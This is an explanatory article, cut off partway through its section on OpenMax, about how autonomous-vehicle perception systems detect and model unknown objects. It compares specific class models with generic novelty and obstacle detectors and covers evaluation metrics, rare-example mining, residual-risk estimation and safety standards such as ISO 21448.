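# Specific and generic models of unknown objects in autonomous driving perception

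## The choice between naming the unexpected and detecting it in general

An autonomous vehicle's perception system turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of distance points) into a description of the surroundings that driving software can act on. Engineers train most of its components on labelled examples of a fixed set of things, such as cars, lorries, pedestrians, cyclists, road and pavement. Public roads also contain things outside this set. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) mentions an overturned truck on a highway, a trailer with a tree on it, a stop sign on a billboard and a vehicle being towed. One driver rarely encounters any of these, but a large fleet running the same software encounters them often. Engineers call these kinds of object and event, which are each rare but together common, the long tail.

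To prepare for the long tail, designers can either decide in advance which unexpected things matter and model each one, or add a general detector that flags anything unfamiliar or in the way without identifying it.

### From a sensor frame to a driving decision

In each frame, which is one camera image or one lidar sweep, detection draws a box around each object and attaches a class and a confidence. Segmentation gives every pixel or lidar point a class, including those on surfaces such as road and vegetation. Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates each object's velocity. Prediction extrapolates the likely paths of moving objects, and planning picks a trajectory that stays clear of them.

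In Autoware, an open-source driving stack, detectors can output only the twelve labels in *ObjectClassification*, a message format for ROS (the Robot Operating System, a widely used robotics framework): unknown, car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, over-drivable and under-drivable. Most of these labels name kinds of object, but "over-drivable" describes whether the vehicle can drive over something, such as a leaf. Autoware's tracking and prediction modules run after detection and work on the detected objects, so an object that detection misses has no predicted path.

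Alongside the classified objects, Autoware sends the planner a set of obstacle points, which are lidar points from anything the vehicle should avoid, whatever its class. The *euclidean_cluster_nodes* module in Autoware.Auto, a related project, finds objects among such points in a simple way. It removes the ground points and groups the rest by distance into clusters, each roughly one object. This requires no class list, but some judgement about materials remains, since the Autoware documentation counts kerbs, bollards, trees and walls as obstacles but not grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers or plastic bags.

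### What a closed-set model does with an object outside its list

A closed-set model must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. According to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), most deployed object detectors are still closed-set. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, noted the same limit in several established lidar detectors.

The detector may produce no box at all for an unfamiliar object. Training makes this more likely because unlabelled objects in the training images count as background. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) ran a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K on general photographs of objects it had not been trained to detect. In one of the two photo collections, 59% of the images produced no detection above the confidence threshold. Many of those photographs look nothing like a street,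 so the figure does not estimate how often a car would miss a real obstacle.

A segmentation model must assign a class to every pixel, so it may label an unexpected object as part of its surroundings. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) shows street images in which a standard network labelled visible obstacles as road, which a planner would treat as free space.

The model may also force the object into a known class. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts these scores into shares that sum to one, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The shares rank the known classes against each other but do not measure whether any of them fits, as *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) points out. In that paper's test on bird photographs, a classifier wrongly accepted 16% of unknown birds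 as known species. Among the unknown birds that it labelled with at least 90% confidence, the rate was 44%.

Whether a detector mislabels an unknown object or misses it depends partly on how much the object resembles a known one. Montoya and colleagues tested a detector trained on everyday classes such as dogs, cats and horses on similar-looking unknowns such as foxes and zebras. It gave a known class to 32% of them, and a simple confidence check correctly flagged another 11% as unknown. When they tested a version trained on driving data on unknowns very different from anything in its training data, it gave a known class to about 5%, and the check flagged about 1%. The detector drew no matching box for the remaining 94% or so.

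These errors differ in severity. The planner can still avoid a horse that the detector labels as a cyclist, though it may predict the wrong movement. If the detector misses the horse, the planner treats the lane as empty.

### Specific models and generic detectors

A specific model is a class, rule or training set made in advance for one named kind of unexpected object or event, such as a "horse" class or a rule for flooded roads. It supplies a name, which brings expectations about weight, movement and danger. It does not cover kinds that nobody thought to include.

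A generic detector flags unexpected things without naming them. There are two sorts, and they test for different properties. A novelty detector tests whether an input resembles the training data or the known classes. A class-free obstacle detector tests whether a physical object occupies a place, whatever it is. The two disagree about quite ordinary objects:

| | In the way | Not in the way |
|---|---|---|
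| **Known class** | Parked car: only the obstacle detector should flag it | Lane marking: neither should flag it |
| **Unknown class** | Mattress: both should flag it | Odd billboard: only the novelty detector should flag it |

The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has a separate track for each task. Its anomaly track covers objects of unseen classes anywhere in the image, and its obstacle track covers anything on the road, known or unknown. Chan, Lis and colleagues added the obstacle track partly because class boundaries are fuzzy. A rickshaw could be seen as a new class or as a strange car, but it blocks the lane either way. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) instead treats obstacles as present in the training data and anomalies as absent from it. The lidar dataset *DriveOSS* (2026) counts an object as an anomaly only if it falls outside the known classes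 and lies on or right beside the drivable surface, which excludes benches and bus shelters away from the road.

Using a novelty detector to find obstacles therefore tends to produce false positives. *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) describes pixel-wise anomaly detectors as unstable for this task because they flag any unknown region, whether or not it is an object. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* reports the same problem on road surfaces unlike those in the training set, where the new texture counts as an anomaly.

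Object types can also move from generic to specific detection over time. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) estimate how often each type of anomaly occurs, so that frequent types can become classes of their own. *Data collection from highways* (2026) takes a similar approach to roadside traffic counting. When no trained model exists for animals, lost loads or farm machinery, it starts with a class-free motion detector, then uses the detector's image crops to train the model that replaces it.

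Four cases serve as examples throughout. In each, a car needs to determine whether anything is there, what it is, and what to do.

| Case | Is anything there? | What is it? | What should the car do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress on a motorway | Yes, but low and hard to see from far off | Absent from the usual class lists | Brake or change lane, as traffic allows |
| Loose horse | Yes, and large | "Animal" in some lists, absent from others | Slow early, keep a wide distance, expect it to bolt |
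| Overturned lorry | Yes, and very large | A known class in an unfamiliar position | Stop, and expect people on foot and spilled cargo |
| Flooded lane | Nothing stands above the road | Water of unknown depth | Stay out unless it is clearly shallow |

For the mattress, knowing that something solid lies ahead is almost enough to choose an action, and a name adds little. But the horse moves, and a planner that treats it as a static object will pass too close. A detector with "lorry" on its class list may still miss the overturned lorry, since training images overwhelmingly show lorries upright. A class-free obstacle detector misses the flooded lane altogether. A novelty detector might flag the strange reflections, but it might equally flag a harmless wet patch, so the argument for a specific model looks strongest for the flooded lane.

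### Taxonomies of corner cases

Researchers usually call such situations corner cases, edge cases or anomalies, and many use the words interchangeably. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. An edge case is a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention, while a corner case arises when several individually normal conditions coincide, such as moderate rain, a bend and dense traffic. An anomaly is data that deviates strongly from what is expected. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly but not an edge case, because it poses no difficulty for the car. The paper also separates data-driven ways of finding edge cases from knowledge-driven ones, in which experts anticipate situations that no dataset contains. Specific models often begin with the knowledge-driven approach.

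The most influential classification, in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021), orders corner cases by how hard they are to detect in theory. Pixel-level cases are faults in the image. Domain-level cases change the look of the whole scene. Object-level cases are unfamiliar objects, and scene-level cases are familiar objects in unusual places or numbers. Scenario-level cases appear only over a sequence of images. Later work extended the scheme beyond cameras. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) groups the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers and adds a "method" layer for failures of the learned model itself, and *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) sets out counterparts for other sensors, such as laser errors. Bogdoll's dissertation sorts all of these into external anomalies, which occur in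 the environment, and internal ones, which originate in the system. A pedestrian in a costume unlike anything in the training data can be both if the model fails to detect the person.

These schemes rest on examples that people find unusual, and this is the objection that Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, raise against them. Traffic jams appear in the older lists as anomalies, yet some commercial driving systems operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the training data instead. If $x$ is a sensor sample, $y$ its label and $P$ the distribution of the training set, a corner case is a new sample with $P(x,y)\approx 0$. It comes in two kinds:

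- In a semantic case the label is new, $P(y)\approx 0$, and so is one part of the image, while the image as a whole looks normal. A mattress on a sunny motorway is an example.
- In a covariate case the labels are familiar, $P(y)>0$, but the whole input looks different, $P(x)\approx 0$. Fog is an example.

| Level | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues | Restatement by Schmidt and colleagues |
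|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, glare from low sun | Covariate |
| Domain | Heavy snow, driving on the left in Britain | Covariate |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | Semantic |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the road, a demonstration | Either, or no corner case at all |
| Scenario | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | Only partly covered |

The definition fits the lower levels well and the higher levels poorly. At the scene level, a tree lying in the road is a corner case only for a model that has learned where trees belong. The paper is not quite consistent about this level, which its text assigns to semantic cases but its mapping table marks mainly as covariate. Some scenario-level cases fall outside the definition because the difficulty is not visible in any single frame, as when a parked trailer hides a pedestrian. Schmidt and colleagues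 leave such cases to future work on temporal context.

One useful consequence of their definition is that something stops being a corner case once engineers add enough examples of it to the training set. A horse is novel to a model trained on the 19 standard classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of city street images, but not to a model trained with an animal class. Of the four running cases, the mattress and the horse fit easily at the object level. The overturned lorry falls between object and scene, and the flooded lane has no obvious place in the older scheme.

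### How researchers measure detection

Most generic detectors output an anomaly score, a number per pixel, point or object that should be higher for unknown things. A threshold turns the score into a flag. Suppose a detector scores 2,020 pixels, of which 20 belong to a mattress and 2,000 to the road. Lowering the threshold catches more of the mattress and raises more false alarms:

| Flag scores of at least | Mattress pixels flagged | Road pixels flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
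|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 45 | 75% | 2.25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 200 | 95% | 10% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Recall is the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal pixels that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown. FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% recall, is 10% here.

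The other two metrics summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen mattress pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen road pixel, with ties counting half. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision (AP) weights each precision by the recall gained at that step and adds the results: $0.5\times0.5 + 0.25\times0.25 + 0.2\times0.087 + 0.05\times0.01 \approx 0.33$.

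The same detector therefore scores 0.96 on AUROC but only 0.33 on AP, because obstacles are rare. With ten times as much road and the same spread of scores, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AP would drop to about 0.055, because there would be ten times as many false flags for each correct one. Obstacles are also rare in real data. In the obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, they fill 0.12% of all pixels, or about 0.3% of the road area that counts towards the score.

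AP and FPR95 can also rank methods in opposite orders. On that track, Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 52.6% and an FPR95 of 47.1% for a method that repaints the road and looks for differences. A method that regenerates the whole image had a lower AP, 37.2%, but an FPR95 of only 4.7%. The pixels that the repainting method scored highest were more often obstacles, but it scored some obstacle pixels so low that catching 95% of all obstacle pixels meant flagging nearly half the road. Large objects dominate pixel counts, so the benchmark also scores connected regions with $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP+FN+FP)$, where $TP$, $FN$ and $FP$ are the numbers of regions found, missed and falsely flagged.

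Readers comparing papers can misread these metrics in two ways. First, the 95% in FPR95 can refer to known or unknown samples. Montoya and colleagues set their thresholds so that 95% of the known samples are accepted as known, whereas the convention in anomaly segmentation is to set them so that 95% of the unknown is detected. Second, for object detectors, AUROC and FPR95 cover only the boxes the detector produced. With one scoring rule, the driving-trained detector in *FindMeIfYouCan* reached an AUROC of 91% but found only 4% of the unknown objects.

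## Adding particular objects and events in advance

Suppose a developer wants its cars to recognise loose horses. Its engineers search the fleet's driving logs for horses, and people label the results. The engineers then add a "horse" class to the detector or write a rule for the planner. If there are too few real examples, they make synthetic ones. Finally, they retrain the detector and test it on horses that were not in the training set. The steps are much the same for mattresses, road works and flooded lanes, though the hardest step can differ.

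### Finding rare examples

Almost all driving is uneventful, so the search has to discard most of it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, a robotaxi operator in the United States, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. An automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then removed some 70% of those as ordinary driving, which left about 0.03% of the total. The search sorted the logs into eleven categories, including construction zones, special vehicles and "foreign object debris", such as animals and furniture.

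Waymo's search combined hand-written rules with language models that also accept images. The rules run on the output of perception software, which consists of boxes, tracks, map positions and predicted paths. If the software missed an object, the rules have no box to match. Rules alone are therefore probably better at finding familiar objects that behave oddly than at finding odd objects.

Other mining methods search by description. In *VLMine* (2024), a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together) describes each image, and uncommon keywords in the description mark it as a likely long-tail example. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of rarity. If $n_e$ of $N$ images contain an element $e$, its score is

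$$r(e)=\log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

where the constant $\alpha$ stops extremely rare elements from dominating. With 100,000 images and $\alpha=1$, a mattress that appears in 9 of them scores 9.2, and a car that appears in 90,000 scores 0.1. An image's score is the sum over its elements, adjusted for how many there are, so that a busy but ordinary street does not outrank an empty road with a mattress on it.

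Engineers who know which objects they want to add can search for them by name. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) presents an open-source system that takes a plain-language list of classes, passes it to several detectors, and picks images for labelling by the number of matches. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) adds outlier detection, then selects scenes containing particular rare objects for labelling and training.

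A search by name finds only the kinds of object that someone has thought to name. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues developed a method at Waymo that needs no names, described in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). They trained a 3D detector on a small labelled set and ran it over unlabelled logs. For each object it found, they took the detector's internal feature vector $x_i$, and a second model estimated the probability density $p(x_i)$ of such vectors. The rareness score $r_i=-\log p(x_i)$ is high for objects with few similar examples. Labellers then took the rarest objects first. The method is a novelty detector that runs offline, so a false alarm wastes some labelling time but does not make a car brake.

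Rare objects are easy to confuse with hard ones, such as a distant or half-hidden car, because detectors are unsure about both. More examples of the hard ones help little, since the sensor data are ambiguous. In a variant of their method, Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors, measured how much they disagreed about each object, and discarded objects that were far away or had few lidar points. Vehicles over seven metres long, which stood in for rare objects, made up 2.6% of a random selection and 13.7% of a selection by disagreement alone. Discarding the hard cases raised this to 24.6%, and the density method reached 30.6%.

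A small amount of extra labelling improved detection considerably. The baseline detector was trained with human labels for 10% of the training set and automatic labels for the rest. Adding human labels for 1,268 more objects, about 3% of those remaining, raised average precision on large vehicles from 43.6% to 57.1%. A detector trained with human labels for everything reached 60.2%. When the team instead used the true labels to pick out large vehicles directly, only detection of large vehicles improved. A developer that mines for horses would probably improve detection of horses and little else.

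### Choosing a class or a rule

A labeller draws a box around an object such as a horse and picks a class for it. The developer has to decide how broad the class should be. The class "animal", which Autoware uses, combines the scarce examples of horses, cows and deer, but it leaves the planner with the same assumptions about a horse and a cat.

Sometimes the detector needs more varied examples of an existing class rather than a new class. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones. The overturned lorry is a similar case.

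Events are harder to label, because what matters is often how ordinary things relate to each other. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs. At the fixed sign the car stops, lets the person cross and drives on, but in front of the worker it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. The stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. Labellers therefore have to record states and relations as well as bounding boxes, and engineers may add an explicit rule, such as staying stopped while the bus's sign is extended.

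Modeling road works requires several object classes, such as cones, barriers and temporary signs, and a rule that these take priority over the painted lane markings. A flooded lane doesn't fit naturally in a bounding box, so it requires a surface class for standing water. It also requires a cautious rule about entering the water, since a camera cannot measure depth through muddy water.

### What a name adds

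Once the detector can classify something, the planner can look up facts about it that the sensors have not measured. The rough entries below show the kind of information that can be stored for a class.

| Named class | Size | Likely motion | Cost of contact | Usual manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose horse | Over 2 m long, and tall | May bolt in any direction | Severe for the horse and for people in the car | Slow early, then wait or pass wide |
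| Mattress | About 2 m long, flat or on edge | None, unless wind or traffic moves it | Moderate, and it may jam under the car | Change lane or brake |
| Row of traffic cones | Each under 1 m | None | Slight, but people may be working behind them | Follow the path they mark |
| Flooded lane | Edges unclear | None | Anything from spray to a stranded car | Stay out unless it is clearly shallow |
| Stopped school bus | About 12 m long | None, but children may step out | Severe for a child | Stop, and wait until the sign folds back |

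Knowing an object's usual size helps because a sensor rarely covers a whole object. Lidar returns points only from the surfaces facing it, so a detector that recognises the back of a lorry can extend the box to a lorry's usual length, while a detector without that class can use only the points from the back. Knowing how harmful a collision would be helps when every option is risky. Braking hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind is sensible to avoid a horse but needlessly dangerous to avoid a plastic bag.

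The school bus is probably the best argument for defining specific object classes in advance. A class-free obstacle detector would register a stopped school bus as a large stationary object, and if it were in the next lane, the obvious response would be to drive past. The duty to stop comes from traffic law and from knowing that children get off buses, so a system can't infer it from the object's shape.

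Naming an object also brings in assumptions about typical members of its class, which can be wrong for that object. A planner designed on the assumption that lorries eventually move off may predict a path for an overturned one or make the car wait behind it.

### Making synthetic examples

Developers cannot stage enough real crashes and floods for training, so they also simulate them. A simulator supplies exact labels, and engineers can repeat an event with small changes. In *SDAC*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The dataset's "normal" images, 1,861 for training and 796 for validation, show cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles in clear weather. Separate test sets cover rain and fog (396 images), lorries and buses (377), loose objects such as boxes and cones (375), and accidents with an overturned vehicle and a person lying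 on the road (297).

SDAC also has short sequences leading up to a crash. They follow seven patterns, such as something running into the road. For each pattern, the researchers set parameters and searched for dangerous combinations. In one example, a person steps out from behind a parked bus, and the parameters include the car's speed, the person's speed and the distance between them when the person starts walking.

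Detectors trained on the normal images did much worse on the unusual ones. A segmentation network without a bus class labelled an overturned white bus as a building. These results show that simulation is useful for testing, but they are weaker evidence that it is useful for training. A detector trained on simulated horses may still fail on real ones, because simulated images differ from camera images in texture, light and noise.

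A newer approach starts from real footage of rare events and generates only what is missing. Many such events are captured on dashcam video, which shows one view, but driving models usually take input from several cameras. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the camera's path from the video and used a video-generation model to fill in the side and rear views. They then fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model that produces a driving path from camera images, on such data and tested it in simulation on 53 rare events with two runs each. The scores below run from low to high, and the collision rate is the average the paper reports with them.

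| Fine-tuning data | Average score | Collision rate | Road works score | Uncommon vehicles score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% | 0.683 | 0.575 |
| 10,000 random driving examples | 0.716 | 11.1% | 0.936 | 0.733 |
| With rare events, side views generated | 0.748 | 0% | 0.935 | 0.717 |
| With rare events, side views real | 0.764 | 0% | 0.938 | 0.758 |

Generated views came close to real ones, so dashcam footage looks usable as training data. Random driving data, with no focus on rare events, accounts for about 85% of the paper's headline rise from 0.534 to 0.748. Rare-event data made practically no further difference on road works, and on uncommon vehicles the version with generated views scored slightly below the random-data version. The drop in collisions from 11.1% to zero is more encouraging, although 11.1% looks like only two events out of eighteen. Both would have been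 at complex intersections, the only category where the random-data version still collided.

### Retraining and its side effects

After retraining, engineers have to test everything again, including what worked before. When Liu and colleagues added events from a second source, Waymo's rare-event videos, the score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699, and collisions reappeared there. They attribute the drop to Waymo's videos containing few of the junctions with cones or a person directing traffic that dominated the first source.

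Retraining can also fail to fix the case it targets. Koopman suspects that this happens more with end-to-end models, which learn to drive directly from sensor data, because it is hard to work out which examples would change a particular unwanted behaviour. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), for example, describes robotaxis that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded another violation about eight weeks after the company's November software update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The initial stops suggest that the cars recognised the bus but misjudged how long to wait, and the reports do not show a failure of recognition.

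### How long the list would have to be

Even if every addition worked, the developer would still need to know when the list was long enough. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) listed things to consider when validating a self-driving car and warned that no such list is likely to be complete. Under road users and moving objects alone, they included parades, funeral processions, draft animals, wind-blown objects, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft.

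Whether the gaps matter depends on how the missing kinds are distributed. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles and fixes everything it finds.

| | World with 100 kinds of surprise | World with 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind appears once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
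| Kinds seen during testing | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

Testing turns up about a thousand surprises in either world. In the world with 100 kinds, fixing those kinds nearly solves the problem. In the other world, almost every surprise is a new kind, and fixing all the ones found makes the car only 1% better. A long tail in which the rare kinds together account for most of the risk is called a heavy tail.

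Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the argument to the decision to put cars on the road. They imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving, 10 million miles of road tests and a much larger set of simulations based on the recordings. If a kind of event occurs at random, once in 100 million miles on average, the chance that the recordings contain no such event is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and the chance that the road tests contain none is $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%. The simulations do not help much, since they draw on the same recordings. If there are many such kinds of event, the car will keep meeting ones that the developer has never seen, and together they may occur far more often than once in 100 million miles. A clean test record is therefore evidence that the car is safe, but it leaves considerable uncertainty.

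The usual reply is that fleets are growing. A thousand cars encounter as much in a day as one car does in years, and a software update can reach all of them. In Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds of surprise, a fleet that has driven 100 billion miles has encountered about 63% of them. If each fix works the first time, surprises per mile have also fallen by about 63%, to one every 2.7 million miles. In reality, some kinds are more common than others and turn up first, so the early fixes should bring the largest gains.

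A larger fleet reaches 100 billion miles sooner, as this reply says, but it still meets roughly 63,000 surprises on the way, because it has to encounter each kind at least once to discover it. It also meets more surprises per day until developers fix enough of them. In his 2026 article, Koopman attributes the growing public concern about edge cases to fleets expanding into more cities and driving more miles. How much harm this does depends on whether a first encounter tends to be a crash or a near miss. If near misses are much more common, as Koopman and Wagner expect, a developer that records and investigates them can learn most of what it needs before anyone is hurt.

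### Estimating how much is still unseen

Neither side of this argument can say in general how heavy the tail is, but a developer can estimate it from its own log of surprises. The tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which *Good–Turing frequency estimation* traces to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. It gives the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind nobody has seen yet:

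$$P(\text{next surprise is of an unseen kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of surprises in the log and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once, known as singletons.

If a surprise in the log had arrived last, it would have been new only if it was a singleton, the only one of its kind in the log. The share of singletons, $N_1/n$, is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be new. If kind $j$ has probability $p_j$, the expected value of $N_1/n$ is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. This is exactly the expected chance of meeting an unseen kind after $n-1$ surprises, so for a log of $n$ the estimate is on average very slightly too high.

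Suppose a fleet has logged 200 surprises, and 120 of them are the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is $120/200$, or 60%. Adding those 120 kinds to the list would be worthwhile, but more than half of the next batch would probably still be new. If only 10 of the 200 were the only one of their kind, the estimate would be 5%, and the list would already cover most of what the cars meet. With a count that small, chance could easily move the estimate by a few percentage points.

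The method can distinguish Koopman's two worlds even when the number of kinds is unknown. After a billion miles and about a thousand surprises, the world with 100 kinds would have almost no kinds seen only once, giving an estimate near zero, while the world with 100,000 kinds would have about 990, giving an estimate of 99%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The world stays the same.** The estimate treats past and future surprises as draws from one fixed distribution. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to Oslo, or from summer to winter, starts drawing from another one, and new kinds of vehicle and new traffic rules have the same effect. This is the most important assumption and the least realistic.
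- **Surprises are independent.** One storm can flood thirty lanes and put thirty similar entries into the log. These raise $n$ but add no singletons, so the estimate comes out too low.
- **The log is complete.** If the cars do not notice certain surprises, those never enter the log, and the estimate says nothing about them.
- **People sort surprises into kinds consistently.** If the log has separate entries for horses, cows and deer, it will contain more singletons than if all three count as animals. The useful level of detail is the one at which a single fix works for the whole kind.

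Logs from different software versions also should not simply be added together, because horses are no longer surprises once a retrained detector handles them well. The estimate also counts kinds of objects and events without weighting them by harm. It therefore doesn't distinguish a remaining 5% made up of odd billboards, which is acceptable, from a remaining 5% made up of people lying on the road, which is not.

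### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with this kind of gap. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which concerns hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design or performance is not good enough. If a detector has no horse class and overlooks a horse, nothing has broken, so the older standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, does not cover the error. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four areas into which ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios. The examples here are added:

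| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: the developer knows that the car brakes too late for horses | Area 1: the car reliably stops for a parked lorry |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: nobody has found out that the car drives into flooded underpasses | Area 4: nobody has tested a street parade, but the car would handle it |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on how a particular system behaves in it, so a horse on the road can be in area 2 for one car and area 1 for another. A successful specific model moves a scenario from area 2 to area 1. Mining the fleet's logs moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can work on them.

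*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) goes through the standard's requirements clause by clause. The developer must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios. For unknown ones, it must demonstrate "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria, which requires statistical testing. Before release, it must also define how it will monitor the cars in the field, because new hazards may be discovered and conditions such as traffic rules may change. The risk in an area depends on how often its scenarios occur and how much harm they do, as well as how many there are.

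ISO 21448 therefore accepts an incomplete list but requires an argument that what is missing is rare or mild enough. It gives limited help in making that argument. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for the size of the hazardous set. They reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not produce scenarios that meet the standard's requirements. Rabe (2026) adds that the standard still lacks explicit support for managing machine-learning datasets, where much of the work on a specific model takes place.

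The Good–Turing estimate could supply part of the missing argument. If a fleet meets one surprise per million miles and 5% are of unseen kinds, it meets an unseen kind once every 20 million miles. If one in ten of those leads to a crash, the fleet has one such crash every 200 million miles, which the developer can compare with its acceptance criterion. Confirming that rate directly on the road would take far longer. To show with 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than once in 200 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without one, and in principle start again after any major software update.

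Because of this burden, Koopman and Wagner doubt that a developer facing a heavy tail could afford to find enough unknown hazards before release. They propose releasing a car when testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation of safety, provided the developer commits to reducing the uncertainty afterwards. To monitor cars after release, they propose using ANSI/UL 4600, a 2020 standard for evaluating autonomous products. It defines safety performance indicators, which are measurements from operation tied to specific claims in the developer's written safety argument. These indicators cover both crashes and early warning signs such as near misses. For example, if the argument assumes that cars keep a safe distance from animals, an indicator could count how often they come too close. A rising count would show that the assumption is failing before a collision occurs.

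Under the proposal, the public has to accept some uncertainty at the start, and the developer has to act on bad news. The proposal also depends on the cars registering unexpected objects and events. If a car drives past a horse without detecting it, the log may contain no near miss to investigate. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur, and that cars will also need a way to detect when they are facing something new.

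## Flagging whatever does not resemble the known classes

Most novelty detectors reuse a network trained to recognise cars, people and road surface, so they don't need pictures of unknown objects such as mattresses or loose horses. The hard part is measuring how closely an input resembles what the network has learned.

### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes correctly while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An ordinary linear classifier treats each image as a point in a space of measured features and divides that space with a flat boundary. Everything on one side gets the same label, however far it lies from the training examples. In the paper's example, a classifier trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon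 as a dog because it falls on the dog side of the boundary, although the training images included no raccoons.

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. Their measure of open space risk is the share of a class's territory that lies there:

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space that gets the label, and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both $O$ and the training examples of the class.

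Suppose a single feature, on a scale that ends at 10, separates cars from everything else. The training cars have values between 4 and 6, and anything from 3 to 7 counts as near them. A classifier that labels everything above 3 as a car covers 7 units, 3 of which are open space, so its risk is $3/7$, or 0.43. An upper limit at 8 reduces the risk to $1/5$. The paper's method, the 1-vs-set machine, similarly adds a second flat boundary, so that a class no longer takes up half of the space.

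Minimising this risk alone would favour a classifier that accepts almost nothing. Open-set recognition therefore minimises $R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets the balance between the two. The definition of $R_O$ does not specify how to measure "far" or which features to use. It also measures open space by volume, although real unknown objects are unlikely to be spread evenly through it.

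### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) brought the idea to deep networks. In their view, the obvious rejection method, a minimum softmax probability, rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Raising one logit far enough always raises that class's probability, even when the input looks nothing like the training data. OpenMax, their replacement for the softmax layer, adds a check on distance and works with a network that has already been trained.

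The preparation has two steps for each class:

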